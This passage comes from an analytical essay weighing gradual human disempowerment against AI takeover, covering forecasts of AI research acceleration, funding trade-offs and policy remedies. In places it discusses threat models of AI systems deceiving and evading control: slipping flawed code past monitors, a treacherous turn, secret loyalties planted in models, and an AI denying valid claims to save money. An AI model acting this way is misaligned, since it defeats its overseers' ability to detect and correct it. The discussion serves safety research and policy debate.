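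Their expected dates then began to move earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is defined as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had moved only slightly earlier between then and August.

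The largest revision came in November, mainly because of a study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research, using internal data on released and unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. Growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

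Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. A model improves when its developer trains it with more computing power or uses that power more efficiently, and researchers mostly contribute to efficiency. If computing power and efficiency used to contribute equally, researchers would have to improve efficiency three times as fast as before to double total progress without adding computing power any faster (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).

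Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't give them more of it. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the acceleration. Tripling the pace would take nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for this first step is about four to nine times. As researchers use up the easier ideas, keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, so the increase needed today might be ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

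Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

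Greenblatt had also underestimated the pace. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The new figures support the fast takeoff that Greenblatt described in 2025 as his main expectation, and therefore his preference for working on misalignment.

Christiano's 2019 essay contained the slow scenario that Davidson compares to gradual disempowerment. But in a recent interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, there could be superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

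METR's estimate is uncertain for several reasons. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

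In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. So the evidence for faster research doesn't show that a takeover was already possible.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He debated Kokotajlo on 27 November 2026 in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed most about a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI research so much that ten years of progress might take six months, even without more chips. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

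That date is separate from takeoff speed, since AI could improve slowly until 2039 and then very quickly, or pass human ability in 2028 and take ten years to go much further. But if Erdil is right about 2040, AI will spend more than a decade getting better at human jobs before it can do all of them, and drift would have a long time to take effect. Even Kokotajlo's figure allows for slower progress, so neither forecast justifies ignoring what happens in a longer transition. But someone who accepts Kokotajlo's forecast has a much stronger reason to deal with misalignment first.

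### Does society speed up too?

All this evidence is mainly about the takeover time, and much less about how quickly institutions would stop needing people or how quickly people would respond.

In Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*, measurable progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario predicted, but OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. This is slight evidence against the idea that adoption will trail far behind ability. But revenue is a poor measure of dependence, because a law firm that pays for AI may still need all its lawyers. General-purpose agents also struggled to attract wide use that year, as the scenario had predicted.

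Responding to AI progress may take longer than it seems, because the public can't see much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump in ability and otherwise steady progress. The speed-up became clear once METR included Anthropic's internal models. Voters and legislators who judge AI by the products they can use may think they have more time than they do.

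Society could also react before AI forces it to. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios assume technology changes first and people follow. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks expectations about AI could have similar effects, and uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt break in society caused by the approach of advanced AI, whether or not the technology ever arrives.

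This is a serious problem for any argument that infers the speed of social change from the speed of AI progress. Slow progress could bring sudden unrest if people thought their jobs were about to disappear. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems, so one country could face a coup while another was still debating the use of AI in its tax office. But the paper gives no rates for these reactions, and they needn't all help. Dockers who believe a forecast of superintelligence in 2027 might strike while the ports still need them, but a government that believes it might automate the ports sooner, for fear that a rival will do it first.

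## Where does extra effort do more good?

Someone can accept that gradual disempowerment could happen, even within a few years, and still think nobody should leave takeover research to work on it. A researcher choosing a project, or a funder with another million dollars to give, has to ask how much difference extra effort would make to each danger. The critics have several reasons to think it would make less difference to gradual disempowerment than to takeover.

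Takeover-focused researchers consider gradual disempowerment less likely than takeover, and Davidson's tenfold estimate gives a rough sense of the difference. They also find the research tasks vaguer. Someone who works on AI control can build a test in which a model tries to slip flawed code past a monitor, then count how often it succeeds. It is much harder to say which specific tasks someone hired to keep culture aligned with human interests should do. Researchers know of few remedies, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

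Efforts to prevent gradual disempowerment also face broader opposition, since the pressure to replace people comes from every firm, ministry and army that would gain by it. By contrast, only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a safety method that they all adopted could make a takeover considerably less likely. Duvenaud himself predicted to Wiblin that politicians will promise to keep humans in charge and stop AI from taking people's jobs, but that competition will leave them no workable way to slow automation. He meant this as a warning, but it is also a reason to doubt that more spending on policy would achieve much.

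In the discussion under the paper, Roger argued more specifically for protecting the conditions that he thinks keep some humans in power: AI that doesn't lie blatantly, no strong AI rights, and no war that could destroy humanity. Losing any of them would be catastrophic in many scenarios besides gradual disempowerment, so he suggests working on each one directly instead of trying something more "systemic". For example, a better way to catch an AI that falsifies a company's accounts would help against fraud and takeover as well as gradual disempowerment.

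Roger's advice is sensible for anyone who agrees that those three conditions are nearly enough, but it is less useful to someone who thinks people could lose their influence even while all three hold. One of the paper's authors mostly agreed with him about the conditions, but added that much of the reason to care about gradual disempowerment is that it makes a takeover more likely. If so, some systemic work is also work on preventing takeover.

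### A small group in 1990

A commenter on Mowshowitz's review argued that the scenario's pessimism is a reason against early work. If people lose their power because millions see the problem but can't persuade society to act, persuasion should be even harder now, when few people work on AI safety and the danger sounds less believable. Solutions are also harder to find before anyone has seen the problem.

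The commenter imagined a tiny group in 1990 that foresaw the democratic backsliding and fake news of about 2020. The group had a mediocre reputation and $0.1 billion a year, the commenter's figure for the whole AI safety community. It seemed unlikely to the commenter that this group could have fixed the problems by starting early, because people in 2020 couldn't fix them. The commenter called this intuition very fuzzy and wasn't sure the argument was correct.

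The analogy is a good reply to anyone who thinks foresight is enough, but laws are often easier to write before an industry exists to defend them. In 1996 the US Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from legal responsibility for what their users post. Two members of Congress drafted it when most Americans weren't online. By 2020 both main presidential candidates had called for its repeal, but Congress left it in place.

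The 1990 group, with $100 million a year, could probably have influenced the wording of that law. But it might not have known what to ask for, since people still disagree about whether holding websites responsible would improve public debate. People who worry about gradual disempowerment today are in close to the same position, with plenty of leverage but too little knowledge.

Takeover researchers are also trying to solve a problem before they have seen it in full. In a separate discussion, another commenter doubted that most technical researchers could make important progress on AI safety yet, because it is hard to know which problems will matter once AI is much more capable. The commenter expected highly underwhelming results even if a major country immediately spent $100 billion on it. Takeover researchers can at least experiment on today's models, whereas no one studying gradual disempowerment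 can experiment on a country that no longer needs its people.

### Probability times progress

A simple formula shows what the critics' argument needs. A unit of effort, such as one researcher's year, is worth roughly

value = probability of the outcome × proportion of that risk the effort removes

Suppose an AI takeover has a probability of 20%, and total disempowerment without a takeover has a probability of 2%. These figures are invented, but the gap between them is like the one Davidson guessed. If a year's work removes a thousandth of the takeover risk, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points. To do as much good, a year's work on gradual disempowerment has to remove a hundredth of the disempowerment risk, which is ten times the proportion. The critics expect it to remove a smaller proportion because the research is vaguer, so they have a strong case on these numbers.

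Other estimates reverse the result. A commenter who replied to Roger in 2025 put the probability of "something in the ballpark of gradual disempowerment", extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy at about 40%. They gave 20% to AI scheming against people, and suggested 10% for a direct takeover after mitigations such as AI control. With 40% and 10% in the formula, work on gradual disempowerment does as much good as takeover work if the proportion of risk it removes is only a quarter as large.

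The two calculations differ by a factor of forty, largely because their probabilities are for different outcomes. The invented 2% covers only cases in which every human loses power. The commenter's 40% also includes rule by a few people, which Davidson considers much more likely, and the loss of democracy, from which a country might recover. The 10% has already been reduced to reflect the expected benefit of work to prevent takeovers, but the commenter didn't mention a similar reduction for the 40%.

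A fair comparison would weight each outcome by how bad it is. If the outcomes in the commenter's 40% were on average a quarter as bad as a takeover, the two problems would have equal expected harm. The comparison would also have to account for how much of the 40% a particular project could affect. Work on preventing coups, for instance, would leave much of it unchanged.

Duvenaud's estimate is much higher, but it doesn't fit the formula. When Wiblin asked him to divide the probability of a bad outcome between sudden and gradual disempowerment, he gave a single figure of 70% to 80% for "doom" by 2100, meaning a world that has lost almost everything he values. He added that the figure would be only 5% to 10% if he thought a future of flourishing competition between unfamiliar beings was good in itself. So two people who expect the same events could give probabilities of catastrophe that differ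 about tenfold because they value different things.

All these estimates date from 2025. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in November 2026 is a reason to raise the probability of a takeover, especially an early one. It may also raise the probability of gradual disempowerment, because firms will have better replacements for their staff sooner.

### Are the easy gains still available?

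The formula leaves out how much work people have already done. The first researchers in a field can take the most promising projects, which leaves less promising ones for those who join later. Supporters of work on gradual disempowerment can therefore argue that the next dollar should go to it because it has received little funding so far.

Figures for the two areas are sparse. The $0.1 billion a year in the 1990 analogy, about a millionth of world output, was a commenter's estimate for AI safety as a whole. 80,000 Hours lists four organizations where people might do research on gradual disempowerment: ACS, Forethought, Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities. All but ACS work on many other subjects. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* says that "far too few people" work on power concentration, and that they are mostly at Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI,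 the writer's own organization.

Suppose, for illustration, that takeover research has $100 million a year and gradual disempowerment research has $5 million, and that each doubling of the takeover budget removes 10% of the remaining takeover risk. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each extra $1 million removes, on average, while a budget doubles.

| Takeover probability | Gradual disempowerment probability | Gradual risk removed per doubling | Reduction per $1 million on takeover | Reduction per $1 million on gradual disempowerment |
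|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 2% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 40% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 40% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.16 |

In the top row, gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as a takeover, but an extra dollar spent on it does twice as much good because its budget is a twentieth the size. If research on it is five times less effective, as in the second row, an extra dollar does more good preventing a takeover. The lower rows use the commenter's broader category and count all its outcomes as equally bad, so they make work on gradual disempowerment look better than a weighted comparison would.

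A small budget doesn't guarantee easy gains. If nobody knows what to do, a field can double its spending without getting better results. A new subject may also need a minimum number of people before anyone makes progress, because a lone researcher has no one to check the work. The second row is therefore closer to the critics' view than the first.

Under the assumptions in the top row, extra money should go to gradual disempowerment until it receives about 8% of the two areas' combined budget. Under those in the second row, its share should be about 2%, which is less than it has now. A commenter on *AI Safety work is starting to make real progress*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared avoiding the worst outcomes to passing an exam and reaching a flourishing future to getting an A. The commenter thought most effort should go towards passing, but perhaps 5% to 20% should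 go towards the harder questions.

The same commenter had learned about gradual disempowerment and now thought that a pass "might not be very valuable at all". This complicates matters because the benefit of solving one problem depends on whether people solve the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover and, if none happens, a 2% chance that people gradually lose power. Eliminating the takeover risk would raise the chance of avoiding both from about 78% to 98%. If the second risk were 50%, eliminating the first would raise that chance only from 40% to 50%.

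Work on gradual disempowerment has a similar weakness, since it achieves nothing if a takeover comes first. Mowshowitz, who takes this danger very seriously, calls facing it "the good scenario" because humanity would have to survive everything else first.

Alignment research could also make gradual disempowerment more likely. In another discussion, a commenter asked whether AI safety was worth pursuing if success led to a world where most people had lost power. A hospital will let its AI make more decisions if it trusts the AI, so progress on alignment could speed up the replacement of people. Estimates of what alignment research achieves should count this effect, though it is a poor reason to leave AI misaligned.

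### Do the two problems compete for the same people?

The commenter who drew the 1990 analogy also asked Duvenaud what fraction of work should go to each danger. Duvenaud didn't give a fraction, but said work on a "treacherous turn", in which AI behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power, was still underfunded in absolute terms. He also conceded that gradual disempowerment was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline".

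He thought the division might not matter much, partly because the two kinds of work might need different skills. 80,000 Hours suggests that, alongside machine learning, backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science may be particularly useful for gradual disempowerment. A historian who studies how parliaments gained control of taxation would probably contribute little to a team that examines the inner workings of a neural network, so takeover research would lose little if she moved from history to gradual disempowerment.

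The argument is weaker for people who could work on either problem. Duvenaud led a team at Anthropic that tested whether models were aligned, so he could have worked on preventing a takeover instead of on gradual disempowerment. The argument doesn't apply to money, since a foundation can spend the same dollar on either problem. The critics' case is therefore stronger for technical researchers and funders than for historians.

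Duvenaud's other reason was that gradual disempowerment might be part of the alignment problem, and that AI loyal to one person or organization would eventually start working on it for them. This supports the critics more than him, because it is part of their case for waiting.

A few months later he was more forceful. He told Wiblin that ordinary research on loss of control was still "massively underinvested in", and that he was still very worried about sudden takeovers. He thought the question of how to align civilization was even more underinvested in relative to its importance, but "way harder to make progress on". He didn't say how he weighed the greater neglect against the greater difficulty.

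He also admitted that the subject is in one sense less neglected than it looks, because thousands of political scientists and civil servants already work on improving institutions. Better forecasting, government and coordination would all help, and hardly anyone opposes better institutions. He thinks the neglected work is designing institutions with language models as a new tool, for a future in which the design might determine whether people get good outcomes at all.

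AI companies don't seem to have filled that gap. Duvenaud wrote that he had spent two years asking people at the major companies, including founders, what a good future would look like in detail once AI can do everything people can. Almost none had thought about it much, and he never heard of a plan that went much beyond solving alignment and avoiding an arms race. The closest was a checklist by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, which he thought barely covered power, the state and what people would do. This is one person's account of private conversations, but Duvenaud was well placed to hear of a plan if one existed.

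A commenter on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* suggested that the shell games Kulveit describes also lead to neglect, because each specialist leaves the problem to a system they know less about. The critics can answer that they have examined the problem and found it less important, rather than assumed that somebody else will deal with it.

Projects that are ready to start are scarce, but some exist. ACS's experiments on AI bargaining, for example, could have used more money, though their results might not have changed anyone's priorities.

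### What does 80,000 Hours recommend?

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, labels its profile of gradual disempowerment "Exploratory". The label describes how deeply the organization has investigated the problem, so it isn't a low score. But 80,000 Hours rates extreme power concentration "highest priority", and its top-rated problem is takeover by power-seeking AI. It considers the replacement of human workers one of the fairly likely mechanisms of power concentration, so part of what Kulveit and colleagues describe already falls under a problem with the highest rating.

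The profile on gradual disempowerment gives four reasons someone might not think the problem very pressing:

- If people avoid the other dangers from AI, advanced AI will help them with this one.
- AI that isn't scheming against people is very unlikely to contribute to an existential catastrophe, even if it causes some disempowerment.
- There may be no good solutions.
- Gradual disempowerment might not be an existential catastrophe, because the future that followed could be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives.

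The arguments about help from AI and about scheming both concern probability. The last objection concerns how much people would lose, and Duvenaud's answer about competition shows how much can depend on that. Only the objection about the lack of solutions directly concerns what extra effort could achieve, and it is also the one that research could most easily change.

80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various gradual disempowerment scenarios are, and finds them hard to separate from power-seeking AI and from questions about the moral status of digital minds. It still thinks some people should probably focus on the problem. Its best guess is that they should do research to understand it better, and that more people should move into policy once researchers know which threats and solutions to take seriously. Greenblatt and Davidson could accept this advice and continue their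 own work, because it doesn't require takeover researchers to switch topics.

### Is it worth paying to define the problem?

Early research can be valuable even if it prevents nothing directly, because it helps people estimate the numbers in the formula. Wiblin said the subject was at a "beta version" stage. He thought researchers should debate how strong each effect would be, discard some and map perhaps half a dozen scenarios that a decent number of people found plausible. Duvenaud agreed, and said he was giving an amateur's analysis partly to provoke historians, economists and sociologists into doing better.

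Duvenaud thinks most economists still build models in which machines end up complementing human labour, and that too few have tried to model anything else. Wiblin replied that even if machines complementing labour is the most likely outcome for the next decade, a 5% chance of a different one would justify having some people study it.

Another commenter, replying to Kulveit, thought that most people ignore these threats because they seem vague while other threats seem more obviously real. The commenter suggested working through possible futures in as much detail as possible. If someone says that the state will handle the problem, for example, researchers should work out what the state might look like in five years. This takes little effort and could persuade either side. Davidson did something similar when he wrote out the best case against his own view.

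Duvenaud mentioned several projects that already have a definite task. Turan, one of his co-authors and the chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which requires turning claims such as "people can no longer advocate for their own interests" into something they can measure. Other researchers use language models to simulate a village or a small economy and see which arrangements stay stable. Duvenaud admits that these simulations are still ridiculously oversimplified.

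He is also working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, on a language model trained only on text written before about 1930. They can ask it how likely particular headlines from 1940 are, and improve the method until its forecasts are good. They can then apply the method to a model trained on text up to 2025 to forecast 2035.

The project partly addresses the complaint about vague tasks, because researchers can score its forecasts against what happened. But a method that works well on the 1930s might fail on a decade in which machines replace most workers, because every headline in the test comes from a time when most work still needed people.

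## Which measures reduce both risks?

If a measure makes both a takeover and gradual disempowerment less likely, people can support it without agreeing about which danger is greater. The more such measures there are, the less the dispute over priorities matters to legislators and AI companies, though researchers still have to choose what to study.

Greenblatt chose his list of measures for people who worry that most humans will lose power once their labour has no value, so he left out work aimed specifically at misalignment, engineered diseases and power grabs. Kulveit and colleagues list a wider range of measures but describe each in less detail.

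### Opening up AI models

Greenblatt's most original proposal in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* is "mandatory interoperability for alignment and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. A law or a shared norm would require AI companies to give outsiders every technical interface they need to customize a model and try to align it differently. As well as typing instructions to the model, outsiders could retrain all of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and attach tools that read its internal activity.

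Many firms could then sell their own versions of the same model and compete on how well they serve users. A trade union, for example, might buy an AI adviser that didn't favour employers or the company that built the model. Independent inspectors would check that AI companies weren't tampering with the interfaces. Under a stricter arrangement, the companies would give their model weights to several secure third parties, which would run the interfaces.

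Greenblatt compares this to unbundling in telecoms, where the company that owns a network has to let rivals sell services over it. British households, for example, can buy broadband from many companies that use BT's lines instead of laying their own. An AI company would likewise keep its model and could earn roughly as much from it, but it would face much more competition in the part of the business that determines whom the model serves.

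Someone who can retrain a model to be loyal to its user can also retrain it to help build a biological weapon. Greenblatt would add a layer of protection against misuse that could cause mass deaths, and reserve the tightest restrictions for such misuse. Otherwise, companies would have to sell access as a commodity, without terms of service that gave them substantial control. At a minimum, they would have to be open about those terms and how they ban users.

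Companies have already used this kind of control. *AI Neutrality* (2026), which proposes rules against discrimination by model providers, gives the example of Windsurf, a coding start-up that relied on an Anthropic model it had fine-tuned. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI might buy the start-up. The union would be just as vulnerable if an AI company could withdraw its adviser during a strike.

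One commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that access to fine-tuning would spread power. The commenter argued that AI companies are powerful because they earn the profits and have more advanced AI than the public, and that fine-tuning changes neither. Someone replied that firms selling fine-tuned versions might capture some of those profits. The gap between public and internal AI is harder to close with fine-tuning, which is one reason Greenblatt also wants companies to release models more often.

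The closest existing law is in the European Union, where the European Commission specified in July 2026 how Google must open its Android phone software to rival AI assistants. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), rivals will get access to 12 of the 13 features in an April draft of the decision, most of them by August 2027. These include responding to a spoken wake word and taking actions inside other apps. The decision gives people a wider choice of assistants, but it does not give anyone the right to realign Google's own model.

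To use five of the most valuable features, rivals must first obtain certification from Google's parent company, Alphabet, or from a body that Alphabet approves. Alphabet can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users. Some kind of check is reasonable, since an assistant that can operate a banking app could do a lot of damage. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) points out that broad interoperability conflicts with another EU law, under which secure products should allow only strictly necessary access. But the Commission has let a dominant company screen its own competitors. Greenblatt's plan would have the same weakness if AI companies decided what counted as misuse, so somebody else would have to apply the standard.

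Legislators would also have to decide who is responsible for a modified model. *The regulation of fine-tuning* examines when a business that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider under the EU's AI Act, a status that significantly changes its legal duties. If a small modification brought heavy legal duties, only large firms could afford to offer the alternatives that Greenblatt wants.

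### Who gets to see what AI can do?

To raise public awareness, Greenblatt proposes transparency, continued release of new models, and demonstrations of what they can do. He hopes people who understand what is coming will demand interoperability and loyal AI representatives, and will negotiate while they still have power. Frequent releases would also bring those representatives closer in ability to the AI that companies use internally.

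Transparency and frequent release can conflict. A company with a model too dangerous to release can still publish the model's test results and show officials what it can do. This informs people without giving them a dangerous tool, but they still can't use the better model for advice. Rushing the release to narrow the gap between the company's models and the public's would leave less time to find out whether the new model was misaligned.

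Recent rules deal mostly with transparency about severe dangers. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* describes requirements that start in January 2027 for model makers with more than $500 million in revenue. These companies must follow strict protocols to stop users from creating bioweapons or autonomous hacking tools, audit these efforts every year and report incidents promptly. Incident reports could reveal a model trying to escape control, but they probably wouldn't reveal that a ministry had stopped needing its staff, because no single event in that process looks like an incident.

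It also matters who receives the information. In March 2026 the European Commission published draft rules for enforcing the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) points out how broad the Commission's powers of access could be. A well-informed regulator can help prevent a takeover even if it keeps what it learns confidential, but citizens who want to defend their own influence need to see at least some of the findings.

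### Should everyone get more AI?

Greenblatt is sceptical of helping AI spread through the economy or building tools that make people more productive. Businesses already have huge incentives to do both. Supporters hope these measures will prolong the period in which powerful AI exists but people still add a lot of economic value. Greenblatt suspects that faster growth might barely prolong it, because growth also speeds up AI development. For example, he doesn't consider Cursor, a popular programming tool, a positive development for people with these concerns.

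Drago and Laine cite the same product in *The Intelligence Curse* as a hopeful sign, because it became the fastest-growing AI start-up while keeping a human "firmly in the driver's seat". They want to prolong human involvement so that more people can acquire skills, savings and a share of the AI economy before their labour loses its value. Replying to Greenblatt, Laine called mandatory interoperability a great idea but asked about the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can't collect all the useful knowledge in an economy, because much of it is local and unwritten. For example, a shopkeeper who knows which customers pay late may use AI better than a distant company can. Greenblatt doubts that local data is very important.

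Laine also distinguished between blocking a known path to catastrophe and preserving the conditions that have made life better. He argued that people in the 1950s were right to resist communism even though "freedom good" was a vague principle and the economic evidence wasn't yet settled. His argument is a reason to care whether governments and companies still need people, but it doesn't show that productivity tools will preserve that need. Greenblatt's argument about incentives is stronger on this point, since a donor who pays for better office software adds little to what investors are already spending. Donors could do more by funding tools that nobody profits from, such as software that helps tenants negotiate together.

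Open weights, which anyone can download and modify, divide the two sides more sharply. Drago and Laine worry about a period when a system that can do a skilled job costs about $20,000 a year, a price a company could pay to replace an employee but the employee couldn't easily afford. Open models put downward pressure on prices. Greenblatt thinks local and open models will have trouble competing with the big AI companies' models. He argues that forcing those companies to publish their weights even at high levels of capability would be hard, and very dangerous because of misalignment, biological weapons and a takeoff too fast for people to handle.

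Drago and Laine argue that a rogue AI would find it harder to take over a world in which everyone else also had capable AI. They limit this claim to cases where AI doesn't improve itself extremely fast. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic in 2026 makes that assumption less safe than it was when they wrote.

### The remedies in the original paper

Kulveit and colleagues divide their remedies into four groups, starting with measuring how much influence people have. They would track AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. They would also track how much popular culture AI produces, how complicated new laws are, and what role AI plays in police and security services.

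Several of these indicators would also help prevent a takeover. A misaligned AI or a group of plotters could use unsupervised money and access to an automated police force, so knowing how much of each exists would be useful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests long-term studies to detect a subtle loss of human control over military AI before people have given up their authority. It says researchers first need a formal framework that clearly defines the problem.

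Measurement isn't enough by itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A government might learn that AI made 80% of its procurement decisions and still have no staff who could take over that work.

The second group of remedies limits AI's role. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI may do alone and stop it from owning assets. Governments could tax AI revenue progressively to support people and subsidize human participation in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value is lost to a limit, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that accept the loss may fall behind those that don't.

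As the paper itself notes, taxing AI to pay citizens would also make people who once funded the state depend on it for their income, which would give the state leverage over them. Anyone who seized the government could then threaten to stop the payments. Davidson's proposal to have people invest the money and live on the returns would reduce this danger.

The third group strengthens human influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, AI delegates, and requirements that people be able to understand what AI produces. The authors warn that more democracy isn't automatically safer. If AI-made culture had persuaded most voters to hand over power, a direct democracy would hand it over sooner.

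The fourth group of measures in "Gradual Disempowerment" is research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole civilization of people, institutions and AI systems working for humans. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a compelling picture of what success would look like. Of the four groups, this research is the least likely to help against a near-term takeover, so the critics' objection about priorities applies to it most strongly.

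### How much do the lists overlap?

The ratings in the table are based on how each measure would probably work, because most have not been tested at scale. "Neutral" includes measures whose good and bad effects could roughly cancel out.

| Measure | AI takeover | Human power grabs | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Truthful AI | Helps | Helps | Helps |
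| Checks on whom an AI serves | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Human-in-the-loop rules | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Slower development | Helps | Neutral | Helps |
| International agreements to limit AI | Helps | Neutral | Helps |
| Mandatory interoperability | Neutral | Helps | Helps |
| Limits on AI property rights | Neutral | Neutral | Helps |
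| Yearly payments to citizens from AI taxes | Neutral | Harms | Helps |
| Open weights | Harms | Helps | Neutral |
| Control of AI by one central authority | Helps | Harms | Harms |

Truthful AI helps in all three cases because takeovers and coups both require secrecy, and people can't defend their influence if their advisers hide its decline. Checking whom an AI serves also helps in all three. In AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson discusses coups by leaders whose AI is loyal only to them and coups that use secret loyalties planted in AI systems. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty to a chief executive might also discover that a model has aims of its own. The same audit could show that a welfare office's AI puts the office's budget ahead of the people the office serves.

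Slower development gives alignment researchers more time and lets citizens secure their rights while institutions still need them. It does less to prevent power grabs, because if everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. An international agreement could stop one country from getting far ahead of the others, but it wouldn't stop a government from using the AI it already had against its own citizens.

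Interoperability gets a neutral rating for takeover because it could lower or raise the risk. More outsiders could inspect a model and correct its faults, but more people could also weaken its safeguards or accidentally give it worse goals. The second problem is more severe with open weights, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. For gradual disempowerment, open weights give individuals AI that no company can take away, but they also make limits on AI much harder to enforce, so competition to replace people could intensify.

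The dispute therefore matters much less for choosing policies. A legislator could support the first five measures without deciding whether Greenblatt or Kulveit is right. The dispute remains more important for researchers, because the two dangers require different tests of the same model. A company could show that its AI doesn't lie about its plans, and reasonably say that it was making AI truthful, without checking whether the AI volunteers warnings that users would rather not hear.

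### When should people stop making the decisions?

Human-in-the-loop rules may be worse in practice than the table suggests, because it leaves out their drawbacks. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* seems to treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. It might even increase people's effective control over what happens to them. He compares leaving decisions to humans when aligned AI is available to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and thinks that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake".

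Suppose a benefits office uses an AI that makes one mistake in every 1,000 claims, and the law requires an official to review each claim. If she catches the mistake but wrongly overturns ten correct decisions, the review raises the number of errors from one to ten. But if the AI had learned to reject valid claims to save money, she might be the only person who could notice.

The value of requiring human review depends on the strength of the evidence that the AI is aligned. Davidson objects to keeping people in place "even once we have strong evidence of deep alignment". He added in the comments that, before a handover, people should plausibly demand more of an AI than that it doesn't seek power. Kulveit and colleagues regard their limits as temporary. Both sides could therefore accept human review today, together with a public standard of evidence for ending it.

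They would still disagree about what happens afterwards. Even if the AI never makes a mistake, Kulveit's question about whom it is aligned to remains, because an office with no human staff no longer depends on anyone who might refuse an unjust order. People could stop reviewing individual claims but keep the power to change the AI's goals, replace it and hear appeals. That would avoid most of the errors in the example and preserve more human control than signing every form would. It would work only if some people outside the office could still judge what the AI was doing, perhaps with the help of a separately trained system.

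### Who controls the off switch?

The ability to halt AI would be useful against both a rogue system and a race that nobody wants to continue, but it would also give great power to whoever controlled it. According to a paper summarized by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, halting dangerous AI activities will be difficult later, even if people want to, unless they do the technical groundwork now.

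Drago and Laine therefore oppose pausing AI or putting it under central control. They criticize a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI for a global body that could decide when anyone may train a model with more than a billion parameters, a threshold that GPT-2 exceeded in 2019. The body could also decide when anyone may release a general-purpose model, even if individual countries objected. PauseAI concedes that centralization might worsen takeover risks by creating a single point of failure.

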